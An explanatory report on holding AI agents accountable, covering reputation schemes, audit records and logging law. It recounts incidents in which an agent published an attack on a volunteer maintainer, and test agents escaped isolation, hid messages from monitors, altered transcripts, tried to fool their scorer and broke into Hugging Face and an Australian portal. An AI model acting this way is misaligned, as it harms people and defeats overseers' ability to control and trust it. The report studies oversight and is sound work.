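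A new provider gets its first $300 of trust by paying a $300 fee that it can't recover. This is Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, set so that a newcomer can't immediately steal more than it paid. Dishonest customers could also file false complaints to destroy other agents' trust, but they must first pay honest sellers, and the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what they have paid.

AgentValve limits theft but doesn't remove the temptation described in *Tempting the Agent*. After twenty honest jobs at $100 each, a provider has gained $2,000 of trust, which it can abuse all at once. The system also treats silence as a neutral report once a deadline passes, so the trust becomes available again even if a fraud, like the forged invoice, is discovered later. And somebody has to choose the founding members, whom the design assumes to be honest.

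### The agent that attacked a volunteer

Reputation also works outside markets, through disapproval. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code only because an AI agent wrote it.

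A human programmer who did this could expect other projects to remember his name. Many people read about MJ Rathbun, but nobody knew whose agent it was. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the person responsible later came forward anonymously.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. He said he hadn't asked for the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised. Outsiders can do little to check this. Shambaugh puts the chance that a human was posing as the agent at 5%, according to Slashdot. He thinks it more likely that the agent wrote the post on its own and that the operator was too curious to switch the agent off once the post had spread widely.

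So the disapproval reached the operator, and it may have prompted the apology. But his employer, his colleagues and the maintainers of the next project he approaches can't take the episode into account, because they don't know he was involved. In June 2026 the AI Incident Database still listed the operator as unknown. He could start another agent under another name, and nobody would connect it with MJ Rathbun.

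Shambaugh, by contrast, contributes under his own name, so an accusation against him can turn up whenever somebody searches for his name. The agent could therefore do lasting damage to his reputation while risking only an identity it could discard.

### Whose record is it?

Even a complete record of MJ Rathbun's conduct would be hard to use, because the operator had switched the agent between several AI models. Someone who wanted to avoid the model that wrote the post wouldn't know which one it was.

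A reputation could belong to an instance, a named agent, a version of a model, a provider or an owner. An instance is a poor candidate because it usually ends when its job does. Leibo and colleagues focus on long-running agents that remember past interactions, rather than on the models inside them. In their view, society can hold something responsible only if it has a stable "address", such as a company's registered office. For an AI agent, the address might be an entry in an official register or a cryptographic identifier.

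An agent's name can stay the same while the agent or its owner changes. ERC-8004 identifies each agent with a transferable token, which the owner can sell. The registry clears the agent's payment address after a transfer, but it files ratings under the agent's number, which the buyer takes over. A fraudster could therefore buy a trusted name instead of spending months earning one.

A record of the model version and harness may be more useful to a customer choosing an assistant. If the same version with the same harness paid 30 out of 1,000 forged invoices at other firms, the owner of the building firm can expect a similar rate. She can learn from thousands of other customers, whereas a reference for a bookkeeper covers only that bookkeeper.

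This evidence becomes outdated when the provider updates the model. If an assistant has refused 300 forged invoices in a row, a statistician can be 95% confident that it pays fewer than one in 100 invoices of that kind. But if the provider then installs a different model, those 300 refusals are weak evidence about how it will handle the next invoice. The provider can repeat the test overnight, but it needs months of use to learn how often the new model makes rare errors.

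After an update, a marketplace could keep the assistant's rating but treat it as backed by less evidence. The assistant would then handle only small payments until customers had tried the new version. If the reduction were too large, providers would delay updates, including security fixes, or conceal them. A provider could exploit too small a reduction by earning a good rating with an expensive model and then substituting a cheap one.

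Providers and owners are better targets for deterrence, because they make lasting decisions and have money to lose. A provider's reputation covers all its agents, so the provider can't escape a scandal by renaming one of them. But a large provider's overall score is little help in judging whether a particular assistant checks account numbers. The owner's choices matter too. According to Slashdot, Shambaugh thinks MJ Rathbun's standing instructions were "primed for drama". The operator could have changed those instructions, while the companies that built the models could not.

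AgentValve doesn't apply this kind of pressure to owners. An owner can register several agents, and each has its own trust profile, so an owner with ten agents could cheat with one and keep using the other nine.

If a complaint identified the model version and harness as well as the provider and owner, customers could look up the version before choosing an assistant, and a marketplace could count the complaint against every agent with the same owner. The owner could use a permanent pseudonym instead of her real name, provided that somebody had checked that she had only one.

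Whether anyone can require an agent's owner to register depends on where the agent operates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes shared environments with agreed rules from open ones with no central authority. A marketplace with agreed rules can refuse to list an agent until its owner has registered. On the open internet, someone like MJ Rathbun's operator can leave the owner's name blank, and each project the agent approaches has to decide whether to accept its code anyway.

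## Can anyone prove what an agent did?

Anyone who wants to fine an agent, lower its rating or claim on its insurance has to show what it did. The chance of detection, p in the deterrence condition, is the chance that four steps all succeed. Something has to record the act, somebody has to notice it, the record has to lead to the right party, and a court, verifier or marketplace has to accept it as proof. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, p is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and a stake of about $24,400 deters a $10,000 theft. No stake is large enough if one step always fails, and if one step succeeds only 20% of the time while the others stay at 80%, p falls to about 10% and the stake has to be about $97,700.

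### What a usable record contains

Suppose the owner of the building firm wants to reconstruct the $10,000 payment to the forger. She would need roughly these entries.

| What she needs to know | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The instance, with its model version and harness version |
| For whom | The building firm |
| Under what authority | The owner's instruction to pay suppliers' invoices when they fall due |
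| With which tool and inputs | The bank payment tool, the sum, the account number and the invoice that the instance had read |
| With what result | The bank's confirmation and the time |
| With whose approval | Nobody's, because the harness didn't ask for any |

She needs the invoice to tell whether the forger or the assistant supplied the wrong account number, and the model version to tell whether the provider has replaced the model that made the mistake.

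A harness can allow an action under a standing rule without asking anyone, so a log entry that reads only "approved" could mean that the owner looked at the invoice or that she ticked a box in the settings six months earlier. The recorder that Hua and colleagues designed therefore notes who or what gave each approval.

### A chain with a missing link

Records get harder to use when agents pass work to one another. Say the assistant asks a purchasing service's agent to buy timber for up to $10,000. The purchasing agent finds a seller and tells a payment company's agent to send the money, which goes to a fraudster. The building firm has a record of its assistant's request, and the payment company has a record of the payment instruction it received. The purchasing service kept no record, and its agent's instance ended that morning.

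Nobody can now tell whether the purchasing agent read a forged email, made up the account number or obeyed a dishonest employee of the service, and a different person would be at fault in each case. If the purchasing agent placed forty similar orders that morning, the owner may not even be able to show that this payment was hers.

Passing a job number and the limits of the owner's authority from agent to agent would solve the last problem, but it wouldn't show why the purchasing agent chose that account. Hua and colleagues exclude from their design any work that an agent hands to another agent that has no recorder. The owner can't fix this, because she has no right to install a recorder in somebody else's harness. Reid and colleagues warn more generally of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach.

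A contract could require any party that can't produce its record to bear the loss, as Hua and colleagues' scheme does with a provider that loses its trace. That would give the purchasing service a reason to keep records, provided it had $10,000 to lose.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left an enormous amount of evidence, but finding out who was responsible still took days. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit flaws in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

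OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. It says in its technical report that an alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving one another messages in an internal store of software packages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the store, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline and made repairs, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages.

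Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The alerts worked at least to the extent that people looked into them. In Bovens's terms, a forum had some of the facts but didn't pursue them.

Hugging Face caught the intruders itself, with the help of AI models that sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. The company could list which credentials the attacker had touched, but it didn't know which model had carried out the attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without naming a culprit, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, expects that the attack would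 have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, a possibility Hugging Face couldn't have ruled out for several days.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert, about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, led its staff to an account on an outside service where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting their theft. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package store in its own evidence.

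The match is persuasive because the two companies kept their records separately. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the intruder did, and OpenAI's files showed where the credentials went. But Hugging Face learned the answer because OpenAI got in touch, and an operator with more to hide could have deleted the files and said nothing.

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

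To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of all the agents' activity on the board. Few investigators of human wrongdoing get so full an account. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an internal research model.

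The written reasoning also changed the explanation of why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and some of the agents' logs, which it had recovered from a machine they were using elsewhere. In the timeline Schneier quotes, it concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model acts, but the list of actions fit more than one motive.

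Individual agents, which chose their own names on the message board, were harder to track. The researchers first mistook one of these names for a phase of a project, and realized it was the name of an agent only on their third visit.

Most transcripts had small gaps, and some broke off early. They gave no exact times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 timestamps OpenAI had retrieved. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts, while OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. An outsider would need access to both sets of records to tell how far these findings conflict.

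Other questions stayed open because OpenAI set the scope. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using such message boards since May and attacked OpenAI's own systems after the period ended. The researchers agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. OpenAI gave them free use of its models but did not pay them.

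The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigations. They write that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Eighty-four days

While reviewing old test and training records after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that an agent had also entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the agent accessed non-public statistics on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

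The government therefore heard about the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records, so the delay probably did little damage. If passwords had been stolen, the thief would have had twelve weeks to use them. The delay would also have ruled out compensation under a bond scheme like Hua and colleagues', which normally gives a customer thirty days to file a claim.

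Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. Waiting is a natural instinct, but it deprives the victim of the chance to look for evidence while it is fresh. In the Hugging Face case, two matching credentials and an account name connected the two investigations within a day, which suggests that very little information may be enough. Kwon now agrees that it is better to give notice with partial information.

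He also accepted that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. If the penalty is the same whether or not a company reports a breach, the company has a reason to keep quiet, and perhaps not to search its logs at all. Suppose it pays $100,000 for a breach that it reports, and the victim has only a 5% chance of discovering an unreported one. If the company considers only money, it will report the breach only if being caught concealing it would cost more than $2 million ($100,000 ÷ 0.05).

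Australia is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI says it would support. The company now also monitors training runs as they happen, and an alarm goes off when a model contacts the internet in a way it shouldn't. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, this monitoring allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours.

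### Too much to read

Reviewing the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case at one minute each would have taken one person about 1,170 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time work. Many would likely have taken longer, because the agents wrote in a dense shorthand that the researchers often couldn't follow without a lot of context.

The transcripts were far longer, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A transcript of two million tokens contains about 1.5 million words and would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person 65 years of full-time work.

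Ordinary work can produce as many records as an attack. At the earlier rate of 144 actions a minute, the building firm's dozen instances would produce 69,120 records in an eight-hour day. The owner could read a random sample to see what usually happens, but she would tend to miss anything rare. If ten of 70,000 records reveal a problem, a random sample of 1,000 has about an 87% chance of containing none of them.

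She would do better to have a program list the three or so payments a week that go to new account numbers. But a search like this finds only problems that somebody thought of in advance. Nobody at OpenAI had a search ready for agents that hid messages in folder names.

Investigators therefore use AI models to read the logs. Hugging Face says its models did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers.

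Wijk and colleagues relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, for their analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, too much for them to check properly. In one case it overlooked a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. In another it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For instance, it played down an episode in which an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They think careful people would have made fewer mistakes but couldn't have finished in the time available.

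A second model from a different developer would be a useful check, since it might not miss the same violations as the first. Reviewers could also plant known violations in the logs and count how many the model finds. If it finds 45 out of 50, they can estimate that it misses about 10% of violations similar to the planted ones.

OpenAI reports that a review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test after it knew what had happened, while the staff who looked into the June alert had to decide without that knowledge.

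The expense also limits who can investigate. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. It is spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. A building firm can't run a comparable search, and neither can most of the organisations OpenAI informed.

### Duties to keep records

The European Union's AI Act will require logs from high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 obliges providers to build these systems so that they record events automatically throughout their working lives. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for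 uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

For most systems, Article 12 specifies what the logs must help people do, such as identify risks and monitor the system in use, but doesn't list what they must record. A provider might therefore comply without recording whose authority an agent was acting under. Many agents would also fall outside these articles. An assistant that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, and the Act largely exempts testing before a system reaches the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such testing.

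Six months may also be too short. In October 2026, OpenAI was searching for other intrusions as far back as November 2025. A company that had deleted its logs after the six-month minimum would have had none from about the first five months of that period.

Draft legislation from US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, addresses registration and real-time records. Registration might have revealed who was running MJ Rathbun, if the operator had complied. Real-time records are useful only if someone is watching them or if they go straight to a person who can't be tempted to change them. OpenAI had monitoring in June, and the attack still happened in July.

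*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) also proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that people could look up before dealing with that instance. After an incident, an investigator could use the identifier to find whom to question. In the chain of three agents, the payment company could have refused any order without an identifier.

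An identifier, like an A-corp's signature, doesn't help when an agent breaks in without using it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave themselves away by accidentally leaving behind an account name and a server name. Identifiers are therefore most useful between businesses that want to deal honestly with each other and need to sort out mistakes.

Handing work from agent to agent is partly a problem for technical standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's standards, put delegation and traceability for agents on the agenda of its November 2026 meeting. One of its standards, from 2020, already lets a digital access token name the party on whose behalf a request is made, the program that is acting now and the programs that acted before it. The service receiving the token uses the first two to decide whether to allow access, but treats the earlier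 programs as information only. In the timber example, the payment company's software could use the names of the building firm and the purchasing agent in its decision, but would ignore the assistant that had passed the job on. A stricter standard could require each agent to pass on no more authority than it had received, but the organisation couldn't compel companies to adopt it.

### What a log can't settle

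Even a complete log doesn't show whether an agent acted properly. The owner may know which invoice her assistant read and still disagree with the provider about whether it should have noticed the new account number. In ExploitGym, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of them may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that the agents discussed on their message board. This helps explain why the agents started looking for ways to cheat, but it doesn't settle how much blame belongs to the company that set the tasks and turned off some of its safeguards for the test.

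Logs can also expose sensitive information. A full record of the assistant's work would include much of the building firm's mailbox, with its suppliers' bank details and perhaps an employee's sick note. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained stolen credentials, and the company was glad it had kept them on its own computers by running the analysis there. The owner could store only the tool calls, not the emails, but then she couldn't show what the assistant had read before it paid. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the emails and decrypt them only if there is a dispute, though someone has to hold the key.

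The provider usually holds both the key and the log, and it may be the party the owner is accusing. Signed checkpoints can reveal that it changed a record later, but they can't force it to hand over records it never promised to keep, or to let an investigator ask about May as well as July. When an airliner crashes in the United States, federal investigators take the flight recorders and read them themselves. No such body had the power to take OpenAI's transcripts, so METR and Redwood had to negotiate for them.

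A cheaper option is for the owner of the building firm to have the harness send her a copy of each record as the assistant works. She would probably never open most of them, but the provider would no longer have the only copy.
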